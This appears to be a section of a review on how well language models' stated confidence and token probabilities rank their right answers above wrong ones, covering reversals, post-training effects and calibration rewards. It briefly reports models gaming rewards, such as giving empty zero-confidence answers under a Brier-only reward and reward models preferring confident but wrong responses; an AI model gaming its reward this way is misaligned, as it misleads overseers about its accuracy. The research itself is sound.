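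*Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) suggests that a model's stated confidence depends on which answer it has committed to. The researchers took questions that Qwen2.5-3B had answered wrongly and replaced its answer with a different one. Stated confidence fell by a similar amount whether the replacement was correct or another plausible wrong answer, so it was higher for Qwen's own wrong answers than for the correct ones. This doesn't reverse the AUROC, which compares the answers the model actually gave to different questions. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) also found higher confidence in answers presented as the model's own.

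Asking a model to score its answers several times and averaging the scores only partly helps. *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation* (2026) divides the ranking error of self-evaluation into variance and bias. Averaging reduces variance, which comes from randomness in the sampled scores, but leaves bias unchanged. If a model scores a wrong solution above a right one on average, more scores make the wrong order more likely. Extra votes have the same effect in majority voting when the model's most frequent answer is wrong.

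### Accepting almost every answer

In *The Riddle of Reflection*, Abhinav, Saxena and colleagues (2025) gave five models 96 traditional riddles in each of seven Indian languages, using seven prompts. They then showed each model the riddle again with the model's own answer and asked whether that answer was correct, "Yes" or "No".

For a yes-or-no signal, the AUROC is easy to calculate. A pair is in the right order if the model accepts the right answer and rejects the wrong one, and it is tied if the model gives both the same verdict. Counting ties as half gives

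AUROC = ½ × (share of right answers accepted + share of wrong answers rejected)

| Model | Riddles solved | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39.1% | 100% | 4.3% | 0.522 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 26.7% | 99.6% | 7.7% | 0.536 |
| Mistral-Saba | 18.2% | 86.3% | 43.6% | 0.649 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 15.1% | 96.6% | 10.4% | 0.535 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 10.0% | 95.7% | 42.1% | 0.689 |

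Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted all its right answers and rejected only 4.34% of its wrong ones. This is extreme overconfidence but not a reversal, which would require the model to accept wrong answers more often than right ones. Every answer it rejected was wrong, so a "No" was very informative, but it was too rare to be much use. The accepted answers were correct 40% of the time, compared with 39% for all its answers.

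Abhinav and colleagues conclude that a model's accuracy is inversely related to its ability to recognise its own mistakes. This conclusion compares models with one another, so it doesn't show how any one model ranks its answers. It is also based on only five models, four of them from the Gemini and Llama families. Contrary to this pattern, Mistral-Saba solved more riddles than Maverick and also rejected four times as large a share of its own errors. Weak models may also make cruder mistakes that are easier to spot, and some of Gemini's "wrong" answers may have been reasonable solutions that differed from the answer key.

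Woo and colleagues compared the same two abilities in a larger group of models and found only weak correlations between them on all four benchmarks. On one set of mathematics problems, Llama-3.1-8B solved 64% and Qwen2.5-7B solved 90%, but Llama was slightly better at judging its own solutions (60.6% against 58.1%).

### A small reversal near the top of the scale

One deployed model has an AUROC reliably below 0.5. In *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026) tested Apple's on-device model, which has about 3 billion parameters and is available to developers. They asked it factual questions from TriviaQA and questions from a multilingual multiple-choice exam, and had it state its confidence on a scale from 0 to 100. Its stated confidence averaged 98.8, but only about 29% of its answers were right. The AUROC was 0.471, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.456 to 0.485.

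The interval, based on about 2,900 answers, excludes 0.5, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But the effect is tiny. If the model had used only two confidence values, an AUROC of 0.471 would mean that wrong answers received the higher value about 6 percentage points more often than right ones. Flipping the signal would raise the AUROC to only 0.529. Pandey and colleagues describe the confidence as saturated and uninformative.

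Small features of the test could produce a difference of this size. The figure pools two kinds of question, and the model may have stated slightly higher confidence on the kind it answered less well. The grader also required an exact match after normalising the text, so it may have marked some correct and confident answers wrong. The result did not recur in a second test with free-form answers, where stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.529 on TriviaQA and 0.519 on school mathematics. Agreement among five samples reached 0.749 and 0.789 on the same tasks, so the model's sampled answers contained information about its errors that its stated confidence did not.

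Three other small models, tested on the original questions, had AUROCs of 0.47, 0.50 and 0.52. One would expect this if small models state nearly the same confidence for every answer and chance determines whether each AUROC falls above or below 0.5.

*Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) found a similar pattern with images. The researchers asked Qwen2-VL-2B about degraded pictures. Its average stated confidence stayed between 0.87 and 0.90 in all 19 conditions, even on dim pictures where it was only 22% accurate. The AUROC of stated confidence was mostly near chance and fell below it in one low-light condition, which had about 100 answers. A confidence score taken from inside the model ranged from 0.82 to 0.99.

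Large models also state their confidence within a narrow range. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol stated a confidence of about 98 while answering about 82% of questions correctly. The small differences within that range can still contain some information. Cacioli averaged stated confidence over several small models and found that the average tracked the difficulty of the 524 trivia questions fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.50.

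### A larger reversal on three texts

*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (Lee, 2026) reports much stronger negative relationships in well-known models. Three people had answered the exam question "What is happiness? Are you happy?" by hand. A 17-year-old wrote a formal, hedged answer, a 28-year-old mentioned a home and a full belly, and a 45-year-old wanted season tickets for ice hockey. Six models had to match the answers to the writers and state their confidence in each match.

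Lee introduced the task in different ways. Some sessions gave no context for the texts, some identified them as coming from a biology exam or a survey, and some included a reminder that people adapt their writing to their audience. The correlations below pool all these sessions. The last column roughly converts them to AUROC, assuming that confidence is normally distributed with the same spread for right and wrong answers.

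| Model | Matches | Mean confidence (standard deviation) | Correlation with correctness | p-value | Approximate AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 324 | 67.7 (7.0) | +0.12 | 0.032 | 0.60 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 396 | 88.0 (5.2) | +0.02 | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 309 | 62.4 (12.6) | −0.02 | 0.79 | 0.49 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 201 | 88.3 (5.7) | −0.14 | 0.043 | 0.41 |
| Grok 4.5 | 393 | 73.3 (8.0) | −0.21 | <0.001 | 0.38 |
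| GPT-4o | 396 | 84.6 (7.6) | −0.27 | <0.001 | 0.33 |

The p-values are calculated as if every match were independent, but the three matches in a session depend on each other, because if two are right, the third must be too. Counting each session as a single observation is a crude but cautious correction. With it, the negative correlations for GPT-4o and Grok would still be distinguishable from zero, but those for Gemini and Claude would not.

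A bigger problem is that every session uses the same three texts. Suppose a model always matches the hockey text to the 17-year-old with confidence 90, the formal text to the 45-year-old with confidence 80, and the remaining text to the 28-year-old with confidence 75. Only the last match is right. A hundred sessions would produce 300 matches and an AUROC of 0, but those matches would only repeat the same one right answer and two wrong ones. Repeating the test shows that the model behaves consistently on these texts, but not how it would behave on others.

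Lee chose the texts because their style suggests the wrong age. A plausible cause of the reversal is therefore that a strong stylistic cue makes the model both more confident and more likely to be wrong. On ordinary texts, where formal writing does come more often from adults, the same cue would probably help. The introductions to the texts also differed, and mentioning an exam cut Claude's accuracy from 94% to 69%, so some of the pooled correlations may reflect differences between conditions rather than between answers.

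Comparing confidence between models would also have been misleading. Without context, DeepSeek had the highest average confidence (88%) and the lowest accuracy (23%), while Claude was right 94% of the time with an average confidence of 67%. A program that asked all six models and took the most confident answer would often have picked a wrong one.

Even on an unusual and difficult task, answers that a model rates with higher confidence can still be more accurate. *VIALS* (2026) asked models to interpret images from the life sciences and rate their confidence from 1 to 5. No model was right more than 30% of the time, even among answers it rated 4 or 5. But for the models that used the lower ratings often enough to compare, answers rated 4 or 5 were about 6 to 20 percentage points more accurate than those rated 1 to 3.

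### What stated confidence predicts

If stated confidence is often a poor guide to correctness, it may be a better guide to something else. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, tested whether it predicts what the model will later do with its answer. The experiment had three steps, each in a separate call to the model:

1. The model answers a question.
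2. It sees the question and its answer, and rates how likely the answer is to be correct. The main scale has ten labels, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". Some models also gave a number from 0 to 100.
3. It sees the question and its answer again, and decides whether to give the answer to a user or abstain.

The prompt in the second step doesn't mention the decision to come. Kumaran then used the same confidence rating to predict two outcomes, whether the answer was correct and whether the model later abstained from it, and took the difference:

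decision–truth gap = AUROC(abstention) − AUROC(correctness)

For abstention, the AUROC is the probability that an answer the model commits to has higher confidence than one it withholds. If this AUROC is higher than the one for correctness (a positive gap), confidence is a better predictor of whether the model commits to an answer than of whether the answer is correct.

These are the AUROCs for four models that answered SimpleQA questions without written reasoning. SimpleQA is a set of short factual questions, which Kumaran converted to four-option multiple choice. Token probability here means the probability of the chosen option.

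| Model | Stated confidence: correctness | Stated confidence: later decision | Token probability: correctness | Token probability: later decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.560 | 0.786 | 0.623 | 0.765 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.533 | 0.796 | 0.663 | 0.635 |
| GPT-4o | 0.587 | 0.707 | 0.742 | 0.845 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 0.557 | 0.653 | 0.734 | 0.673 |

On this benchmark and a harder one, MMLU-Pro, the gap ranged from +0.05 to +0.26 for the labelled ratings and from −0.05 to +0.25 for the numerical ones. For token probability, it ranged from −0.06 to +0.14. Overall, the token probability gap was not reliably different from zero. When four reasoning models were each tested on four benchmarks, the gap for stated confidence was positive in 15 of 16 cases, with a median of +0.16.

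The wording of the decision prompt does not explain the gap. The standard prompt included a warning that some questions had no correct option and that it was better to be safe. Removing the warning cut GPT-4o's abstention rate on SimpleQA from 72% to 35%, but the model's gap rose from +0.12 to +0.18.

### Separating commitment from evidence

A positive gap can arise even if stated confidence is only a noisy estimate of correctness. Suppose the model abstains whenever that estimate is below 0.7. Confidence would then predict every decision to abstain or answer, but it would predict correctness imperfectly because of the noise.

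To test this explanation, Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that token probability could account for. For each model and benchmark, he fitted a straight line

stated confidence = α + β × token probability + ε

and used the remainder, ε, as a signal in its own right. If stated confidence were only a noisy estimate of the same evidence, the remainder would be noise and predict nothing. With the labelled ratings, it still predicted the later decision in all eight cases, with AUROCs of 0.54 to 0.77 and a median of 0.64. For correctness, the median was 0.49 and the range 0.40 to 0.58.

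The subtraction alone can produce the values below 0.5, which Kumaran calls an "active reversal". On MMLU-Pro, for example, Gemma 4 gave a numerical rating of 100 in 292 of 296 cases, and the raw ratings had an AUROC of 0.504. Subtracting a multiple of the token probability from these nearly constant ratings leaves a remainder that falls as token probability rises. Token probability had an AUROC of about 0.79, so reversing its ranking should give about 0.21. The remainder's AUROC was 0.215.

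The same effect probably helped push the remainders of the four labelled ratings below an AUROC of 0.5. The raw ratings in those cases had AUROCs of 0.53 to 0.63, so the confidence a user would see still tended to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones.

This problem doesn't undermine the finding about decisions. Higher token probability generally went with committing to the answer, so subtracting it should make the remainder worse at predicting commitment, but the remainder still predicted it. The conclusion depends on token probability being a good measure of the model's evidence, which is less certain for the reasoning models. For those models, stated confidence predicted correctness better than token probability did in four of the seven cases with both signals.

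### Evidence from inside the model

Kumaran also examined Gemma 4's internal activity just after it answered, before it saw the decision prompt. He trained simple classifiers, called *probes*, on this activity to predict the model's later decision and whether its answer was correct. The probe for the decision reached an AUROC of 0.94, while the probe for correctness reached only 0.66. At the end of the question, before the model answered, the figures were 0.68 and 0.53. Most of the information about the decision therefore appeared once the model had an answer to evaluate.

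The two probes used almost unrelated directions in the model's activity (cosine similarity −0.01). Along the decision probe's direction, the answers formed two clusters, the smaller of which contained 15.7% of them, close to the model's abstention rate of 15.3%. Gemma 3 gave similar results, with AUROCs of 0.95 for the decision and 0.64 for correctness.

Some of this difference is to be expected, because a model's decision depends on its internal state, while the correctness of its answer depends on facts it may not have. Kumaran therefore also changed Gemma 4's internal activity directly. He found a direction in that activity that separated high from low stated confidence, removed its overlap with the direction for token probability, and added the result as the model decided whether to answer. Pushing towards low confidence made the model abstain more often on a separate set of 200 questions.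 Pushing towards high confidence had a smaller effect, perhaps because the model already rarely abstained. Stated confidence and the decision thus seem to share an internal cause that is partly separate from token probability.

### How readiness to commit could favour wrong answers

A signal of readiness to commit ranks answers correctly only if the model is readier to commit to right answers than to wrong ones. If the decision itself served as a yes-or-no confidence signal, its AUROC would be

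AUROC = 0.5 + ½ × [P(abstain | wrong) − P(abstain | right)]

Under the standard prompt, all eight models in Kumaran's study abstained more often after wrong answers than after right ones on every benchmark. The difference was 3 to 26 percentage points, which gives AUROCs of 0.51 to 0.63. A model would score below 0.5 if it committed to wrong answers more often than right ones. For example, committing to 80% of its wrong answers and 60% of its right ones would give an AUROC of 0.40.

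Stated confidence in this study was therefore weak rather than reversed. The labelled ratings had AUROCs of 0.53 to 0.65 for the models without reasoning and 0.54 to 0.78 for the reasoning models. The only values below 0.5 were 0.46 for Gemma 3 and 0.49 for Gemma 4, from a cross-validated analysis of numerical ratings on MMLU-Pro, and both confidence intervals included 0.5.

A reversal would require a task where the cues that make the model ready to commit to an answer are more common among its wrong answers than its right ones. Kumaran does not settle which cues matter, but suggests fluency and ease of generation. The misleading style of Lee's three texts could be such a cue, although Lee did not test whether the models would stand by their answers.

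Feedback may also lead models to give wrong answers higher confidence than right ones. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) had models recall whether earlier items in a conversation were "perceived" or "imagined", and collected 72,000 confidence ratings. Confidence depended far more on which model gave the rating than on anything else, and correctness did not reliably predict it. When the models received feedback, the relationship between correctness and confidence turned negative, and some AUROCs fell below chance.

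Confidence might also rise because a model lacks the information to reject a claim. In *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (2025), GPT-4.1 rated its confidence in its own answer to each SimpleQA question and in ten alternatives. The eleven ratings tended to have a higher total when its own answer was wrong. The researchers attribute this to suggestibility, meaning an uncertain model is more likely to accept whatever claim it is shown.

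A higher total confidence across a question's candidate answers doesn't necessarily rank a wrong answer above a right one. Suppose a model gives a right answer 0.90 and its ten alternatives 0.20 in total, while on an unfamiliar question it gives a wrong answer 0.80 and the alternatives 3.00 in total. The right answer still ranks higher. If suggestibility raised the wrong answer to 0.95, the order would flip. Dividing each answer's confidence by the total for its question would restore the correct order, with 0.82 for the right answer and 0.24 for the wrong one.

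## What post-training does to the ranking

Turning a pretrained model into an assistant changes both its token probabilities and its stated confidence. The pretrained model, or *base model*, has only learned to predict the next token. Developers usually fine-tune it on examples of good responses (instruction tuning, a form of supervised fine-tuning) and then apply reinforcement learning, which makes highly rewarded outputs more probable. The reward can come from a model of human preferences, as in RLHF, or from an automatic check of the answer.

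A common explanation for confident errors is that RLHF "sharpens" the model's probabilities. The best-known evidence is the calibration plot in OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 technical report. According to *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (Müller, Popovič and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI documented a higher calibration error after post-training but did not analyze how the confidence scores had shifted. A higher calibration error does not show that the ranking reversed, because the model's more confident answers may still have been correct more often.

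Whether post-training can reverse the ranking depends on how it changes the probabilities. It can, for example, sharpen them or tilt them towards a reward.

### Sharpening

Sharpening raises the probability of every answer to a power k greater than 1, then rescales the results to add up to 1:

p′(y) = p(y)^k / Σ p(z)^k

This is the same operation as sampling at a temperature of 1/k. Within a question, the order of the answers stays the same.

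The order of answers to different questions can change, as it can under temperature scaling. Suppose the top answer to question A has a probability of 0.50 and ten other answers have 0.05 each, while question B has only two answers, with probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45.

| | Top answer to A | Top answer to B |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Power 2 | 0.91 | 0.60 |
| Power 5 | 0.9999 | 0.73 |

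The answer to B starts ahead of the answer to A and ends far behind it. At high powers, the ranking depends almost entirely on each answer's lead over its nearest rival, which is ten to one for A but only eleven to nine for B. Sharpening has corrected the order if only A's answer is right and spoiled it if only B's is, and nothing in the operation favors either outcome.

These cross-question comparisons make up nearly all of a typical AUROC. With one scored answer per question, every pair compares answers to two different questions. Even when Zhou and colleagues scored many responses to each question, 99% of the pairs of a right and a wrong response compared responses to different questions.

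The guarantee within a question also applies to individual texts, not to meanings. Suppose a model gives the right answer in three wordings, with probabilities of 0.25, 0.20 and 0.15, and a wrong answer in one wording, with a probability of 0.40. The right answer has a total probability of 0.60. Squaring the four probabilities and rescaling them to sum to 1 gives the wrong answer 0.56 and the right one 0.44, so most samples would be wrong.

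### Reward tilting

RLHF aims to raise the reward, and sharpening is at most a side effect. In the standard formulation, training maximizes the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model, π_ref. The ideal result is

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β)

where r is the reward and β is the weight of the penalty. A small β lets the reward change the probabilities more.

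Suppose the starting model gives the right answer a probability of 0.6 and a wrong one 0.4. The wrong answer has a reward 1 higher, perhaps because it sounds more helpful, and β is 0.5. The wrong answer's weight becomes 0.4 × e^(1/0.5) ≈ 2.96, against 0.6 for the right one, so its probability rises to 0.83. A reward advantage of just over 0.2 would have been enough to put it ahead. Squaring the original probabilities and renormalizing would instead have raised the right answer's probability from 0.60 to 0.69.

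Tilting can therefore change how the answers to a question are ranked, and the direction of the change depends on the reward. If the right answer had the advantage of 1, its probability would rise to 0.92. Sharpening is the special case in which the reward is proportional to the log-probability the model already gave each answer.

To push the AUROC below 0.5, the reward would have to favor wrong answers on many questions. Suppose it favors them on questions where a wrong answer is more persuasive than the right one, and is neutral on the rest. The wrong answers to the first group could then have a confidence of 0.83, while the right answers to the other questions stay at 0.70. RLHF could therefore reverse the ranking through a flawed reward, even though sharpening alone doesn't tend to.

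### Why reinforcement learning makes models more confident

*Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026) attributes the increase in confidence to a difference in training objectives. Next-token prediction and supervised fine-tuning use a loss that is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the data. Reinforcement learning has no such target, so an answer with even a slight advantage in reward gains probability with each update and can eventually approach certainty.

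If one answer to an ambiguous question is correct 60% of the time and another 40%, a model maximizes its reward by always giving the first. Its confidence is then 1.0 and its accuracy 60%. If this happened on every question, all answers would have a confidence of 1.0 and the AUROC would be 0.5, so confidence would not separate right answers from wrong ones, but it would not rank wrong answers higher either.

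Stated confidence can rise more directly because *reward models*, which supply the reward in RLHF, can favor responses with high confidence scores. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) attached random confidence scores to pairs of responses from a reward-model benchmark. When they compared two copies of the same response, one with a score of 7 to 10 and the other with 0 to 3, the reward models consistently preferred the copy with the higher score, whether the response was good or bad.

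On the multiple-choice benchmark CommonsenseQA, the tested models used a range of confidence levels before preference training but mostly chose levels near the top of the scale afterward.

Rewarding high confidence on every answer is likely to make a model overconfident, but it has a smaller effect on the ranking. Leng and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, and ran 12 tests, covering six datasets with and without step-by-step reasoning. The AUROC of stated confidence averaged 0.56 both before and after training. The lowest value after training was 0.494.

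In another version of the experiment, a quarter of the single-turn training prompts included a request for a confidence score, so the biased reward acted directly on stated confidence. When the resulting model answered without step-by-step reasoning, its AUROC was between 0.498 and 0.525 on all six datasets. On the science benchmark SciQ, it fell from 0.607 to 0.505. Rewarding high confidence everywhere removed most of the information from the confidence scores but did not make them rank wrong answers above right ones.

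Leng and colleagues also tried correcting the reward. One of their methods raises the reward for high confidence when a response is better than the recent average and lowers it when the response is worse. On CommonsenseQA without step-by-step reasoning, this cut Llama's calibration error from 0.173 with ordinary PPO to 0.046, but the AUROC hardly changed, going from 0.582 to 0.584.

### Calibration before and after post-training

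*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) presents a theory of calibration in base models. Its confidence signal is the share of responses that give the most common answer, after responses are grouped by meaning. The paper calls a model *semantically calibrated* if this signal is calibrated.

The argument starts from the training loss. Suppose that when 70% of a base model's samples give the same answer, that answer is right only 60% of the time. The model could lower its loss by giving slightly less probability to its favorite answer on all those questions, and pretraining should produce an improvement this easy to learn. But the model has to adjust its probabilities from the first word, so it must already be able to estimate well how its samples will be distributed.

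The theory therefore predicts good calibration for base models that answer in a word or a sentence. It makes no such prediction for models after reinforcement learning, which are no longer trained to minimize that loss, or for answers that follow a chain of reasoning, because the model may not be able to predict its final answer before reasoning. Nakkiran and colleagues tested models of 0.5 to 70 billion parameters on four datasets and found that only base models answering in a word or a sentence were reliably well calibrated.

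Perfect calibration guarantees an AUROC of at least 0.5, so a well-calibrated base model has some protection against reversal on the questions where that calibration holds. Post-training can remove this protection and make a reversal possible. Nakkiran and colleagues measured calibration, so their tests do not show whether a reversal occurs.

Müller and colleagues ran a short-answer test, separate from their benchmark of long responses to science and mathematics questions. They compared the probabilities that base, instruction-tuned and reasoning models gave to the letters A to D. Many instruction-tuned models put nearly all the probability on one letter. The Mistral models were an exception, and results for reasoning models varied by developer, so the effect probably depends on how each developer trains its models.

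Such extreme probabilities make it hard to set a useful threshold. Xie and colleagues took a version of Qwen3-4B that had already gone through reinforcement learning and had a program look up extra information whenever the model's confidence was below a threshold. Raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions with a lookup from only 25% to 31%. The model's confidence still ranked its answers well, with an AUROC of 0.83 on this set of trivia questions.

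For the long responses, Müller and colleagues found that agreement between samples was well calibrated even in instruction-tuned and reasoning models, unlike stated confidence and P(True). This seems to conflict with the results of Nakkiran and colleagues. One difference is that, on multiple-choice questions, Müller and colleagues had the models judge each option separately as correct or incorrect, and measured agreement on those judgments. That differs from agreement on a freely chosen answer, and three quarters of the options are incorrect. This difference does not fully explain the conflict, because their arithmetic tests grouped responses by the final number and so are more directly comparable.

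Other comparisons of base and tuned models show that calibration does not always get worse:

| Comparison | Signal | Change after instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 3 pairs of models on 3 benchmarks | Answer probability | Calibration error higher in all 9 cases |
| The same pairs and benchmarks | Stated confidence | Calibration error lower in 6 of 9 cases |
| 8 pairs on one classification task | Sequence probability | Calibration error higher in 5 pairs, lower in 3 |
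| 30 models on 8 classification tasks | Stated confidence | Average calibration error 0.29, against 0.19 for base models |

The first two rows come from *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe, 2026). On an easy science test, Llama 3.1 8B was 82.2% accurate both before and after tuning, while its average stated confidence rose from 49% to 90%. The base model had been badly underconfident, so the increase brought its confidence closer to its accuracy. The third row is from *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026), where tuning cut the error of Qwen2.5-7B from 0.173 to 0.066. But on the broad knowledge test MMLU, *Are You Sure You're Sure?* reports that tuning raised the error of the same model's answer probabilities from 0.044 to 0.213.

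*When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the source of the last row and also reports how closely stated confidence followed token probability from one question to the next. The average correlation was weak, at 0.12 for base models and 0.17 for tuned ones, and the difference was not statistically significant. When the researchers compared averages across tasks, models and prompts, the correlation was 0.26 for base models and about zero for tuned ones. They attribute this to both signals bunching near the top of the scale after tuning, which leaves little variation to correlate. These correlations compare the two signals with each other, so they cannot show whether either one ranks right answers above wrong ones.

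### Chat models can still rank their answers

In *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024) tested the ranking directly. They gave 14 chat models questions from five multiple-choice datasets, using two versions of the prompt. They used the probability of the answer letter as the confidence signal. Most of the models were clearly overconfident.

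For the ten most accurate models, the AUROC was significantly above 0.5 in 99 of 100 combinations of model, dataset and prompt, even with a strict threshold that allowed for the number of tests. For the other four, this was true in 20 of 40. These are some of the averages:

| Model | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B | 29.1% | 0.518 |
| Llama 2 7B | 40.6% | 0.573 |
| Llama 2 70B | 58.3% | 0.694 |
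| Mixtral 8x7B | 69.0% | 0.616 |
| Llama 3 70B | 78.4% | 0.817 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.6% | 0.855 |

Across the 14 models, the more accurate ones tended to be better at ranking their answers (accuracy and AUROC had a correlation of 0.83), but they were not significantly better calibrated (accuracy and calibration error had a correlation of −0.21).

The ranking was also useful in practice. Plaut and colleagues let the models abstain when their confidence was low, and gave one point for a right answer, none for abstaining and minus two for a wrong answer. They needed only twenty graded questions to choose a confidence threshold. Abstaining raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's score per 100 questions from 1.7 to 27.0 and Llama 2 70B's from −25.1 to 7.7.

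If a program could not find an answer in a response, the study recorded the response as wrong with a confidence of zero, which slightly favors the signal. This affected only 0.3% of responses, mostly from the weaker models, so it cannot explain the results for the stronger ones. A more important limitation is that the study included no base models, so it does not show whether post-training made the ranking better or worse. It does show that models can go through post-training, become overconfident and still rank their answers well.

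The models in that study are old, but newer ones give similar results. Xie and colleagues found average AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.81 for five models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and GLM-4 families. *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.92 for GPT-5 and 0.64 for the smaller GPT-5 nano, on a medical test with only 108 questions per model.

### Direct comparisons of AUROC

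The most relevant studies measure a model's AUROC before and after further training. None shows a clear reversal caused by post-training.

| Model and signal | Test | Training | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder, average token probability | Programming (MBPP+) | Instruction tuning | 0.439 | 0.565 |
| OpenCoder, average token probability | Programming (MBPP+) | Instruction tuning | 0.523 | 0.509 |
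| Qwen3-4B, answer probability or P(True) | Seven tasks | Reinforcement learning | 0.806 | 0.809 |
| Qwen3-4B, answer probability or P(True) | Seven tasks | DPO | 0.806 | 0.785 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, stated confidence | HotpotQA | Reinforcement learning | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, stated confidence | Mathematics | Reinforcement learning | 0.56 | 0.47 |

The programming results are from Rathnasuriya and Yang (2026), in *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation*, who ran each program to see whether it passed its tests. For DeepSeek-Coder, the base model gave higher confidence to failing programs than to passing ones, and instruction tuning reversed this, raising the ranking score by 0.126 (95% confidence interval 0.045 to 0.209). It is less certain that the base model truly ranked failing programs higher, because its score on 378 tasks is only about two standard errors below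 0.5. OpenCoder's average confidence in its failing programs rose from 0.869 to 0.922 after tuning, but its confidence in passing programs rose by a similar amount, so the ranking barely changed.

Xie and colleagues trained copies of Qwen3-4B on the same data with different methods. Reinforcement learning left the average AUROC unchanged. *Direct preference optimization* (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse responses without a separate reward model, lowered it slightly. The lowest value on any single task was 0.629. Supervised fine-tuning raised the average to 0.879. Qwen3-4B had already gone through reinforcement learning, so the test measures the effect of additional reinforcement learning, not of the first round.

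The last row of the table comes closest to a reversal caused by post-training. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained a base model on mathematics problems with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. On three test sets totaling 2,819 problems, the average AUROC fell from 0.56 to 0.47. With about 73% of the answers correct, 0.47 would be roughly two standard errors below 0.5. Even if the effect is real, it is small, since flipping the signal would give only 0.53. The model had not been trained to state its confidence, and its AUROC on other kinds of question was 0.52.

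Much larger reversals occur in some post-trained models, but there are no base-model results to compare them with. On BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 harder programming tasks, Rathnasuriya and Yang found that two instruction-tuned models had higher average confidence for failing programs than for passing ones. CodeLlama averaged 0.956 for failing programs and 0.943 for passing ones, while Qwen2.5-Coder averaged 0.920 and 0.897. Assuming normal distributions, these gaps correspond to AUROCs of about 0.38. None of either model's 114 highest-confidence programs passed.

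Instruction tuning alone is unlikely to be the reason, because DeepSeek-Coder and OpenCoder were also instruction-tuned and had slightly higher confidence for passing programs on the same tasks. Many of Qwen2.5-Coder's outputs may instead have failed in some unusual way, such as by repeating the same text. That would explain both its high confidence, because repeated text is easy to predict, and its low pass rate on BigCodeBench. It solved only 8.2% of those tasks, against 20.6% for DeepSeek-Coder, although each model solved about 66% of the MBPP+ tasks. Reading the most confident failures would test this explanation.

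A fair comparison also has to compute the signal the same way before and after training. Xie and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.457 for Gemma 3 4B on yes-or-no questions using the answer's raw probability. Dividing that probability by the total probability of the allowed answers raised the AUROC to 0.788. The raw probability also depends on how much probability goes to words outside the allowed answers, and post-training can easily change that without changing what the model has learned about the question.

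### Rewarding calibrated confidence

Damani and colleagues propose a reward that depends on stated confidence as well as correctness. They call the method RLCR, for "reinforcement learning with calibration rewards". The model gives an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1, and receives

R = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The second term is the *Brier score*, a standard penalty for inaccurate probabilities. With a confidence of 0.9, a correct answer earns 0.99 and a wrong one −0.81. With a confidence of 0.1, a wrong answer costs only 0.01.

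If an answer has probability p of being correct, its expected reward works out as

E[R] = p² − (q − p)²

The first term is largest for the answer most likely to be correct, and the second is zero when the stated confidence equals the true probability. The model therefore gains nothing by giving a worse answer or misstating its confidence.

This reward can improve the ranking as well as the calibration. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of being right on half of the questions and a 50% chance on the rest. If it always states 70%, it is calibrated, but its average reward per question is 0.04 lower than if it stated 90% on the first half and 50% on the rest. It can earn the higher reward only by telling the two kinds of question apart.

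The reward needs the correctness term. When Damani and colleagues used the Brier score alone, the model learned to give empty or trivial answers with zero confidence, which is perfectly calibrated, and its accuracy fell to 0%. The choice of penalty also matters. The logarithmic score, another standard penalty, has no upper limit, so a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence can receive a higher reward than an honest guess. A model trained with this penalty gave an invalid answer almost every time in a simple prediction game, but the penalty caused no collapse on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs.

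For the main experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. They removed one of the two essential paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third, so that the model would often lack the information it needed. A second experiment used mathematics problems. The table compares RLCR with ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards only correctness:

| Training and test | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
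|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, ordinary | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| HotpotQA, RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 |
| HotpotQA model on six other datasets, ordinary | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| HotpotQA model on six other datasets, RLCR | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |
| Mathematics, ordinary | 72.9% | 0.26 | 0.47 |
| Mathematics, RLCR | 72.7% | 0.10 | 0.67 |

RLCR improved both calibration and ranking with almost no loss of accuracy. Most of the benefit came from the reward rather than from the text in which the model analyzes its uncertainty. Asking the ordinary model to write this analysis reduced its calibration error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34, while the RLCR model had an error of 0.09 even without it.

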